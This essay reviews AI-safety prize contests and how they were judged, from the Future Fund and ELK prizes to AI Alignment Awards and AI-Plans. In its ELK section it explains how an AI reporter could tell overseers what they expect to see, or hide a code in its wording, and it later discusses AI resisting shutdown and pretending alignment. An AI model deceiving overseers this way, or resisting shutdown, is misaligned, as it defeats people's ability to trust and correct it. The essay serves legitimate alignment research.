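| Claim | The fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
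| If someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically limits its future through losing control of it | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world about as much as such a system would. The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and he meant them as odds at which he would bet on either side.

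An entrant can work out how strong an argument each prize required. If p is a probability, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × K,

where K is how many times likelier the evidence in the essay would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Beckstead's 15% corresponds to odds of 3 to 17. Raising it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, takes a K of 17. Lowering it to 3% takes evidence that favours the opposite side by a factor of only 5.7. By this measure, an essay predicting catastrophe had to be about three times as strong as a reassuring one to win the top prize.

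This could have happened even with fair judges. If a judge's estimate is 15% and they expect the best essay to move it to either 3% or 75%, they should expect to end at 3% five times out of six, because (5 × 3% + 75%) / 6 = 15%. If they expected any other odds, they should already have changed their estimate. So a contest that rewards big changes of mind will probably reward sceptics more often when the judges start from a low probability.

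Beckstead and his colleagues paid only for big changes because these had clearer consequences for their grants and were easier to recognise. They softened this rule by offering $200,000 prizes for any essay that became the standard reference or the standard critique on one of the questions, and by guaranteeing at least six smaller awards. They did not promise to read everything. An essay would probably have needed praise from people they trusted before they engaged with it seriously, which would have disadvantaged unknown writers.

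The fund's staff were the judges, and Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. They therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the biggest prizes but the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay the writer at least $200,000.

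FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. As a result, nobody found out whether offering $1.5 million could elicit an argument that smaller sums could not, and people who had spent weeks on an entry were not paid.

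### The replacement contest and its sceptical winners

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered much less, $225,000 for six winners, and asked only two of the fund's questions. One was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The other was how likely loss of control would be to cause an existential catastrophe if someone developed AGI by 2070. It accepted essays first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day of the Future Fund's announcement, partly so that people would finish and publish what they had begun for the earlier contest.

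Open Philanthropy kept its judges' names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of their estimates, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. It also counted more kinds of contribution as useful than the Future Fund's main prizes had. An essay could shift a judge's central estimate, change the spread of dates a judge thought plausible, or clarify a disagreement enough to show what to research next.

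Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) set out three rounds of judging. One or two judges first read each essay without knowing who had written it, to check that it was a good-faith entry. Among other requirements, it had to be at least 500 words long, engage with the existing literature and not be written by an AI. Up to four judges then read each remaining essay to choose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. In the last two rounds, judges gave each essay up to ten points for changing their beliefs and up to ten for clarifying concepts, with the first score counting double. The rules set no maximum length but warned that judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words.

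The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

- *First prizes, $50,000 each.* Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour does not survive.
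- *Second prizes, $37,500 each.* David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems will by default only pretend to share their developers' aims at under 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
- *Third prizes, $25,000 each.* Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates examined what uncertainty about the inputs does to forecasts of AI risk.

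Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any contest winner received, for its report on a 2022 tournament in which people forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The report was not a contest entry, and Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

Some readers complained that the winners leaned heavily towards scepticism. One was upset because the list made Open Philanthropy look less worried just as the danger was becoming urgent. The organiser replied that the essays had not changed the judges' views much as a group. The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own position, so unsurprisingly the winners were less worried about AI than they were.

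That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't fit well with a scoring system that gave two-thirds of the marks for changing judges' beliefs. The explanation may be that the scores only ranked the essays. If most essays changed no judge's beliefs, one that moved a judge from 20% to 18% could still come first. In that case the Future Fund would have kept most of its money, whereas Open Philanthropy had promised to pay all six prizes. An essay could also challenge a judge without being sceptical. For a judge who put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, the most challenging essay might have been one that argued the risk was higher.

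Readers also asked which arguments had impressed the judges and whether anyone had changed an estimate. Schukraft had written that the judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, but had not said which. One reader expected the writers' and judges' effort to be wasted without this information, because almost nobody would know what to do with the essays. Open Philanthropy had published the judges' range of estimates before the contest, and could have answered much of what readers asked with little effort by also publishing their range after it.

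A perfect answer to the question about 2043 would give a funder only the probability in Forethought's formula, but choosing between projects also requires the other two terms. The question therefore suits an organisation that already knows how it would act on a different probability, as the Future Fund believed it did.

### Fixing a good ending

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safer use of powerful technologies, asked people to start from a future that has gone well, in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. It borrowed the method from novelists and film-makers, who work out an imaginary world's politics, history and technology before setting a story in it. Under the contest's rules, the year is 2045, AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and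 China keep an uneasy balance of power while India, Africa and South America rise quickly. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and "the future is looking bright".

Entrants had to explain how the world got there. They wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for each year from 2022, two short stories about a day in 2045, and brief answers to more than a dozen questions, including how the world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided an arms race, and how long its richest and poorest people lived. They also had to make a picture, film or piece of music. Few people can do all of this, and several commenters said the artwork would put them off. The institute encouraged teams and offered them larger prizes. According to the organisers' podcast, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a team of five would get double a lone entrant's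 prize, which was $20,000 for first place.

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries. The organisers chose 20 finalists and invited public comment before the judges picked the winners. Mako Yass from New Zealand came first with *To Light*. The podcast episode about it (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is about what would happen if AI developers agreed on an inspection process that exposed dangers before release. A team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and a partner institute took a second prize (CSER, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, 2022).

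Because the good outcome is given, entrants have to explain how AI went well rather than argue about whether it will. People who predict or warn often leave that explanation out. Aguirre compared a society with no picture of a good future to a person with no goals. Yelizarova thought hopeful futures were much harder to imagine than bad ones, because a detailed one must include solutions to some of the most pressing current problems. The timeline is useful because it makes entrants fill in the intermediate steps. An entrant who wants inspectors in every large data centre by 2035 has to describe what happened in 2033 and 2034 to get them there.

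But a fixed outcome also hides many assumptions. Many commenters could not believe that a world that had lived with AGI for five years would still have today's great powers and a recognisable economy. One of the organisers answered that the rules deliberately changed one thing at a time and that later contests could be more radical. Aguirre also acknowledged the tension between such a transformative technology and a world that had changed rather little, and thought resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

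A commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, raised a more serious objection. He predicted that people would reach the good ending by assuming helpful facts, such as slow progress or an easy alignment problem. He imagined asking for optimistic stories about Covid-19 in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better than they were, and a government that based its plans on the stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the disease.

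This can happen even if every entrant is honest. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, and the world has a 90% chance of doing well if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. The chance of a good future is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, and in 69% of those good futures (0.18 / 0.26) alignment was easy. Someone who carefully describes the most likely good future will therefore describe a world with easy alignment, and a strategist who copies the plan from that description will be preparing for easy alignment when alignment is probably hard.

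Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants to begin with a realistic world and then describe actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be very difficult, since people can still aim for them, but the facts nobody controls should be likely. He wanted judges to mark down anyone who was "playing on easy mode", and thought it even more important to warn those who hoped to learn from the entries. The Future of Life Institute agreed that good outcomes due to people's choices were more interesting than those due to luck. It said it would consider changing the rules, but the rules on its competition page still have the same starting facts.

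Jackson Wagner's prize-winning world illustrates the problem. He imagined governments that make wiser decisions by using prediction markets and a voting system called liquid democracy. Their economies grow faster, so other countries copy them, and the better-run world then agrees on a safe way to build superintelligence. Wagner admitted that he had made the reforms look effortless when they would be unlikely to succeed. According to the notes in BlueDot Impact's *To light*, military AI also sets off a small accidental war between the United States and China, in which a few ships sink, and the shock helps bring about the global agreement. A strategist could borrow the voting system and the markets, but could not plan on a disaster bad enough to frighten governments and mild enough for everyone to survive.

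Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other stories were about big companies and the climate. He also thought that many contestants did not realise how hard alignment was, so their worlds were too optimistic about it by default. The institute had deliberately looked beyond people who already worked on AI risk, which seems to have contributed to this optimism.

The institute wanted to make people think more hopefully about the future, find policy ideas, meet new collaborators and improve its own messages. Most of its visible results relate to the first aim. It interviewed the makers of eight winning worlds for a podcast, *Imagine A World*, but stressed that it did not endorse any particular idea of theirs. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced a scriptwriting contest as a sequel. An earlier worldbuilding event in 2019 had started several of the institute's policy projects,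 but it is unclear whether the worldbuilding contest started any.

### Briefing a minister

In February 2026 the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, opened a competition that asked people to act as policy adviser to a Secretary of State, a senior minister in the British government. It told them, "We aren't asking for essays." Its forecasters supplied five forecasts, with their reasoning, about events in the next 18 to 24 months. The forecasts covered how independently AI systems could work, jobs in British finance and IT, the risk that an AI investment bubble would burst, decisions by G20 countries on weapons that fire without human approval, and biological threats made easier by language models.

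Each entrant chose one forecast and explained any disagreement with it. They then set out up to three options, explained the risks and costs of each and how to carry it out, and recommended one. The call announced a three-page template, but it was four pages long by the time the organiser described the results. The centre offered no prize money, but promised to publish every entry and send the best to contacts in think tanks, funding bodies and government departments.

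With the conditional prompts that Hobbhahn and Gebauer used, an entrant who must assume AGI by 2027 can hardly recommend doing nothing. Waiting may be sensible when the adviser instead starts from a forecast that gives an event a 30% chance, because the advice has to be something the minister will not regret in the other 70% of cases.

The competition received 29 entries, which the Swift Centre had marked by people with experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy. The organiser had designed the format for an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He complained that most policy work on AI safety reviews technical risks and avoids the awkward details of implementation. He also said that most of it tries to get governments to notice an issue, whereas he had had far more success with finished advice or draft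 legislation, because an idea gets lost or distorted each time one official passes it to another.

He reduces policy to two predictions, what is likely to happen and how an intervention would change that. The centre supplied the first, but as the call describes the template, entrants did not have to quantify the second, which is a pity. Suppose the forecast is a 20% chance of a dangerous outbreak. One option costs £50 million and lowers the chance to 15%, and another costs £400 million and lowers it to 12%. The cheaper option therefore costs £10 million for each percentage point and the more expensive one £50 million. From the 20% forecast alone, the minister could judge how serious the risk is but not how much either option would reduce it.

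The choice of addressee also matters, because a minister's adviser is supposed to serve the minister's country, while a safety strategy has to work for everyone else too. Of the four entries the organiser singled out, one is about preventing deaths from outbreaks linked to language models, one is about British doctrine on autonomous weapons, and one is about protecting India from a crash in the market for AI chips. The fourth argues that a country should build its own means of attacking computer systems with AI. That may be good advice for one government, but the world could become more dangerous if every government followed it.

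The organiser planned to help those who wrote the best briefs reach decision-makers. It is not known whether any minister has acted on a brief. He also saw the competition as a way for experienced professionals, such as diplomats, to try AI policy without first taking another course. It could serve that purpose even if the briefs influenced no government.

### A thousand words for Dwarkesh Patel

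Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, ran a larger contest in the spring of 2026. Patel (2026), in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered $20,000 in three prizes for answers of at most 1,000 words, and more than 600 people entered. He said he was looking for someone to hire. He thought a job advertisement would bring him a thousand CVs but not show him who could think through an unfamiliar problem, so he published questions whose answers he didn't know.

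Entrants could choose from four questions. They could explain why AI progress had not slowed down or how AI companies would ever make money, or they could propose a strategy in answer to either of the other two.

One of these put the entrant in charge of the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI Patel valued at $180 billion. "What exactly would you do? And when?" he asked. He added that naming an important cause was not enough, because the difficulty lay in turning money into results. In the other, the entrant was to answer as the leader of India or Nigeria and say what countries that make no chips, energy, leading models or robots for the AI industry should do to avoid being "totally sidestepped".

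The Foundation question is about one decision-maker with a known sum of money, and the goal is to make AI go well for everybody. The country question is about two very different decision-makers, with no details on what either can spend or get through parliament, and the goal is only to keep their countries from being left behind.

The winning answers differ in the same way. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, took first prize with a plan for the Foundation to end the airborne spread of disease. Her plan has four steps, each with a budget and a range of years, and she names the person she would hire to run the first. The budgets add up to $38–50 billion, less than the $40–60 billion she gives as the total.

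Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI, came second with an answer to the country question. He thought few governments would do better than to "do nothing and ignore populist pressures". Once machines can do all the work, he argued, skilled workers will no longer make a country rich, and investors will put their money where they find natural resources and efficient institutions. He therefore recommended stable laws, low taxes on capital, few obstacles to automation and urgent repairs to basic infrastructure such as Nigeria's electricity grid, but predicted that the governments concerned would probably not follow this advice. Much of the essay is a forecast about politics, which the question encouraged by not specifying what the leader was able to do.

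Patel liked how ordinary Erdil's advice was. By contrast, another entrant had proposed that middle-sized countries threaten American and Chinese chip factories with nuclear weapons. A reader objected that governments had tried policies like Erdil's many times, mostly without success. Third prize went to Michael Li for an essay on how AI companies could make money. One reader thought an AI had written the essay.

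Patel was using the contest to hire, which probably affected which essays won. He told people not to be put off by a lack of expertise and published no scoring system. He wanted to find a good thinker, and a good thinker can write an excellent essay in favour of a bad plan.

Manifund ran a smaller contest at about the same time. Austin (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, asked what systems might manage the "coming torrent of funding", a more general version of Patel's question about the Foundation. Two other questions were about the AI safety scene in San Francisco and how to turn forecasts into better decisions. The winner for each question would get $500 and a bonus. Austin announced the contest on a forum on 20 April, four days before the deadline.

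Austin planned to choose three winners but liked the entries so much that Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* honours 12. Two of the essays had been published before he announced the prize, and another was submitted well after the deadline. A contest this short is partly a way to find essays that people have already written.

One runner-up, the Swift Centre's director James Newport, argued that forecasters spend too long on the exact wording of questions and on accuracy. He thought forecasts were most useful when two people in the same room discovered that theirs were 40% apart. Karnofsky asked planners to state a probability of catastrophe for much the same reason. Austin hoped to publish a retrospective on the prize, but none seems to have appeared.

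### One winning answer, tried on the other questions

Pannu's essay is unusually specific, which makes it a good test of how far an answer to one question can serve as an answer to another. She proposes that the Foundation spend $5 billion on research and trials of lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs but is safe for people. Another $15 billion would guarantee purchases of lamps that met the standard, $15–25 billion would install them, and $3–5 billion would build political support so that governments took over.

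Pannu's essay would be a strong part of a larger safety strategy. Pannu specifies who acts, in what order and at what cost. Given the deep uncertainty, Pannu also sensibly chose a project that would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, since fewer people would catch flu in either case. But the project covers only one kind of catastrophe, a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of AI. The lamps would not affect an AI that turned against its developers.

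It is also slow. The lamps reach hospitals and care homes in the 50 largest cities in years two to four, and schools in years three to six. If transformative AI arrived in three years, most people would still be breathing untreated air. Patel asked "when" but did not ask her to assume an arrival date. If he had, she might have bought existing lamps for the most important buildings immediately and postponed the rest.

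The essay would have done badly in Open Philanthropy's contest. It has no bearing on when AGI will arrive or how likely people are to lose control of it. Pannu does predict that the programme would cut the chance of a respiratory pandemic by a factor of ten, but does not say what the chance is now, so a reader cannot tell whether it would fall from 20% to 2% or from 1% to 0.1%.

Pannu's plan would have fitted the worldbuilding contest much better, where one question asked for a new technology other than AI that had shaped the world of 2045. That fit is a little suspicious, though, because Pannu promises, as the first step, trial data showing that the lamps reduce transmission by more than 30%. The Foundation can fund a trial but can't guarantee that result. A budget that assumes this success in advance is an example of the easy mode that Kokotajlo warned about.

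A minister could not use the essay as it stands either, because it recommends one course instead of comparing several and assumes a larger budget than most ministers have. Only the last step concerns governments, when states take over the programme once pilots in three wealthy countries have cut transmission by at least 40%. A brief would have to begin with that step and explain what the minister should do if the pilots cut transmission by only 15%.

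## Asking for a solution to a stated problem, or for the flaw in one

Readers can doubt Pannu's budget or the results she expects, but they can't prove that her plan would fail. Some organisers have avoided this difficulty by stating a technical problem so precisely that a single counterexample can refute a proposed solution. Entrants can then test their own ideas before submitting them, and judges can look for a counterexample instead of deciding how convincing an essay is. If judges find one, they can publish it so that later entrants don't repeat the mistake.

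The best-known contest of this kind was about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI to tell people what it has worked out. The Alignment Research Center ran it in January and February 2022, when the organisation was a year old and consisted of the researchers Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

### The diamond and the camera

Suppose a company uses an AI to guard a diamond. The AI watches the vault through a camera and predicts what the camera will show next, so it has to work out what is happening in the vault, including things the camera misses. If a thief puts a screen in front of the lens and plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal, people watching the video will think the diamond is safe. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and the company would like to be able to ask it.

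The company therefore trains a "reporter", an extra program that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions about the vault. People can grade its answers only when they know the truth themselves, and two very different reporters would get full marks. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out. A *human simulator* calculates what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the video misleads people, which is when the company needs the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for lay readers, compares the outcome of such training to a coin flip. Entrants had to propose a way to train the reporter that would produce a direct translator.

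The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a kind of game in which the entrant proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world, even if an unlikely one, where it would produce a dishonest reporter. The call listed nine features that such a world might have. For example, translating the AI's calculations might take vastly more computing power than simulating a human, and a thief might tamper with the vault so well that no later check would reveal it. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent, which ruled out the obvious suggestion of installing more cameras.

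An entry that didn't solve the problem could still earn $5,000 if the Center needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The Center offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew, for new counterexamples and for anything that clarified the problem. People could also send a rough outline and, if the Center had time, hear whether it was likely to qualify. The Center made the final decision and admitted that the rules were not fully precise.

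### One proposal and what defeated it

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, but a direct translator's answer depends on whether the diamond is really there. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more with the AI's internal state.

The Center's counterexample was a reporter that treats the internal state as a random number. It uses the number to pick one of the many worlds a person would think consistent with the video, and describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal but are still not honest. Because this counterexample was already on the Center's list, the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

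Many entrants tried a better version, which rewards useful answers. They would train a second AI to perform some task using the reporter's answers, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. Random stories shouldn't help the second AI much. However, the reporter could hide a code in its wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" could stand for 0 and "on the pedestal is the diamond" for 1, and 20 such choices can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) internal states. The second AI would then do well even if the answers only told people what they already believed.

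Entrants answered this by restricting the reporter to short answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. To defeat these entries, the Center had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in facts nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. An organiser can exclude questions about the moon, but if a thief may have tampered with the camera, much of what is in the vault is just as hard to check. The Center thought this counterexample required a substantial new assumption about how unfavourable the world might be, so it gave prizes to the entries that survived the wording trick and honourable mentions to those that did not.

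### What the Center got for its money

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

Gebauer's figure of $275,000 was therefore almost right. His other claim, that the hosts learned of considerations they had missed, is true but incomplete. The Center said several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. It also said that most of them explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

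The Center gave losing entrants unusually informative results. It sorted about 90% of the entries into families and explained what defeated each family. Open Philanthropy's readers had asked for much less after its contest and had not got it. The Center also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls", to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and to mistakes it had no time to correct. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight of the 25 entrants in the first half shared $70,000.

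Karnofsky, who also entered, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire. If so, the similarity of the entries is less disappointing, because someone who rediscovers a research group's ideas in a few weeks is probably worth interviewing. Entering also took little time. One person spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 had the rules allowed it. Another entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged seriously with the problem, and described a friend who had come to Berkeley to work on it and ended up doing safety research at Anthropic.

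Any effect on the problem itself is harder to find. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on how to formalise the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, if two alarms each fail 1% of the time, a person might guess that both fail one time in 10,000, then revise the guess on learning that they share a power supply. The center called this idea central to its approach to ELK, but none of the winning families of proposals was built on it, and there is no sign that a contest entry led to it.

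### A prize with no stated problem

Christiano had earlier funded a contest with almost no restrictions. In November 2017, *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for work with novel ideas about AI alignment published in the next two months. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. Judging would be subjective, and Christiano would make the final decision.

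Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they were so pleased with the response that they tripled the prize money. They held three more rounds.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | About 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
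| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The total is $60,000, although a summary on LessWrong, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, lists the same four amounts and gives $50,000.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) ended the prize because fewer people were taking part each round. One organiser thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that winning carried less prestige as fewer people entered. The table suggests that money was not the main problem, since the average payment per entry rose about fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. A commenter's explanation is more plausible, that newcomers entered early on, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up. The commenter had felt this way by the second round.

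The AI Alignment Prize's open topic probably made the problem worse. Newcomers could only compare their ideas with those of the last winners, many of whom were professional researchers, whereas newcomers to the ELK contest could roughly judge their ideas by checking them against a list of counterexamples.

Readers also disagreed about whether the prize caused any of the work it paid for. First prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper, and a commenter on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* did not see the point of rewarding something already under way. Someone replied that people who do good alignment work should have plenty of money, whether or not a prize prompted it. After the last round, another reader complained that the winners were mostly people who "would have done their work anyway".

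This was not true of all of them. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced that Vanessa Kosoy had won the third round with an essay setting out a research agenda based on learning theory. Kosoy later said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. The agenda was still active in 2023, when ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to it and a possible job for the winner, though it is not clear whether anyone won. Kosoy is one of the few winners who have said that a prize, in her case only $7,500, made the difference.

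One of the organisers concluded from the discussion that a competition was the wrong way to help beginners, who need small, steady rewards and someone to teach them. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month and invited readers to pester him if he didn't. Readers did pester him, but it seems he never published the write-up.

### Two named problems

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards tried something between the two, with open-ended contests on two specific problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing AI that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level may keep running to that end even when the coin is somewhere else. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that does useful work but doesn't resist when people turn it off.

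The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They were looking mainly for people who had never worked on alignment. To save entrants time, they asked for only 500 words at first and planned to invite entrants to expand promising entries. An entry could offer a solution, define the problem more rigorously, or find a new example of it.

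Reactions from established researchers were mixed. One machine-learning researcher counted only one first-author paper at a top conference among the four judges. He thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community couldn't find one senior machine-learning researcher who took its ideas seriously, despite having hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sam Bowman agreed that a large prize, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy", even if the judging was fair. Koen Holtman, who had worked on the shutdown problem, objected to calling a 500-word essay contest a research contest. He also worried that two of the judges believed only a scientific revolution could solve alignment and might dismiss more modest proposals.

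The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. They agreed that exact grading criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things being equal, but said that many core problems in alignment were still too vaguely defined for exact grading. They said students would screen entries only if there were many. The organisers had caused some of the confusion themselves by posting an old version of the rules with a different word limit and deadline.

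Holtman's own view supports their point about vagueness. He thought researchers had already mostly solved the technical side of the shutdown problem, and listed papers with mathematical proofs. Another reader suspected that those solutions would only work for AI systems too limited to do anything very impressive, and a third accepted that Holtman might have solved a toy version but not the real one. If experts can't agree whether a problem is still open, a judge can't simply check whether an entry solves it. Holtman wanted entries on a strategy question that the contest did not ask, which was how to make companies use the existing methods when doing so costs them money.

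AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and announced the winners in July 2023. Seven entries won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000. Open Philanthropy had given $75,000 to support the shutdown contest.

The judges' comments show how much a precise problem statement mattered. The judge John Wentworth wrote that an entry on goal misgeneralisation that won $11,000 was not particularly promising as a proposal, but he praised its author for understanding part of the problem unusually well. A 2015 paper had already formulated the shutdown problem mathematically, and the two biggest prizes for that problem went to people who proved theorems.

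Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 by proving that no AI can satisfy both of two desirable-sounding rules. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one that does better at its task on average. The second is that if one action does better than another whether or not a shutdown happens, the AI should prefer that action, so that it never sacrifices anything to influence the shutdown. The invented numbers below show how the rules can conflict.

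| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A does better than B in both cases, so the AI should prefer A to B. B and C carry the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher average, so it should prefer B to C. By the same reasoning, it should prefer C to D, and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the AI takes, it should prefer another. Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up one of the two rules and explain why that is acceptable. Nate Soares, a judge who co-wrote the 2015 paper, expected this to be useful for analysing other people's proposals.

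Elliott Thornley won the top prize of $16,000. He proved that under fairly weak assumptions, the more useful an AI is, the more situations there are in which it tries to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then went through the assumptions to find the best one to give up, and proposed training AI systems to have no preference about *when* people shut them down. He listed several ways this might fail.

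Like the AI Alignment Prize, the contest rewarded some work that would have happened anyway. One $6,000 prize went to a team that had used language models to write 154 sets of tests for other language models. A project of that size probably didn't depend on the contest.

### Paying people to find the flaw

Finding a flaw in a proposed solution is easier than solving the problem, and some organisers have considered asking only for the flaw. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* suggests asking why "assistance games" are not an adequate solution to alignment. In an assistance game, the AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. The post asks for detailed, original criticism that engages with the proposal's technical specification, so a general complaint that people are inconsistent would not be enough.

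AI-Plans.com, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, put a similar idea into practice in 2023. Its founder, Kabir Kumar, proposed $500 in prizes for the first contest, planned for ten days in August. The criteria were whether a criticism described the plan accurately, identified a specific problem, explained it clearly, supported it with evidence and added something new. In one of the early contests, entrants wrote more than 40 critiques and then refined them to 11. Judges were harder to find, and Kumar was still asking for volunteers in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* after the contest had ended.

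The December contest had better-known judges, including Soares, and a more interesting format, which Kumar's *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* describes. Entrants first listed the strengths and vulnerabilities of published plans on the website. They then debated in pairs, with one person arguing that a particular strength or vulnerability was real and the other arguing that it was not. The next day they swapped sides, and then they wrote up their conclusions. Swapping let someone who knew less reuse the opponent's best arguments and find out how the opponent would answer them.

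The prizes were small, from $150 to $400 for the write-ups and from $40 to $100 for the lists. The list prizes went to the people who added the most critiques, excluding any that other users had voted below zero. This was a poor incentive, because it rewarded ten shallow objections more than one that showed the plan would fail. A participant in an earlier contest encouraged others to join, partly because so few people had taken part that it was "easy money".

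The judges disagreed about what made a criticism good. Third prize went to a critique of an OpenAI paper on using a weaker AI model to train a stronger one. Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, gave it nine out of ten for accuracy and nine for communication. Soares gave it two out of ten. He thought it was superficial because it barely discussed whether the method would help prevent AI from killing everyone. The final score of 6.3 was the average of every mark the judges gave, so Kumar's two marks together counted twice as much as Soares's one.

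Each judge could defend his score, since a critique can describe a paper's weaknesses correctly and still miss the one that matters. The ELK contest largely avoided this problem because the Center had defined failure as a reporter giving wrong answers to questions the AI could have answered correctly. AI-Plans asked for flaws in plans with many aims and did not specify what a plan had to achieve to succeed.

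Kabir Kumar promised to pass the main points on to the researchers so they could improve their plans. No researcher seems to have said publicly that they changed a plan as a result. A contest could make it easier to find out whether a plan changed by getting its author to agree beforehand to answer the best critique.

### A deliverable that judges can run

Judging is easier still when judges can use the entry. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, ran the SafeBench competition in 2024 and 2025, with $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring how safe AI systems are. A judge can run a benchmark on several models, look for mistakes in the answer key and check whether safer models score higher. Judges can reject a broken entry this way in an afternoon, but they still need judgment to decide whether a benchmark measures a danger that matters.

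### Would this work for a whole strategy?

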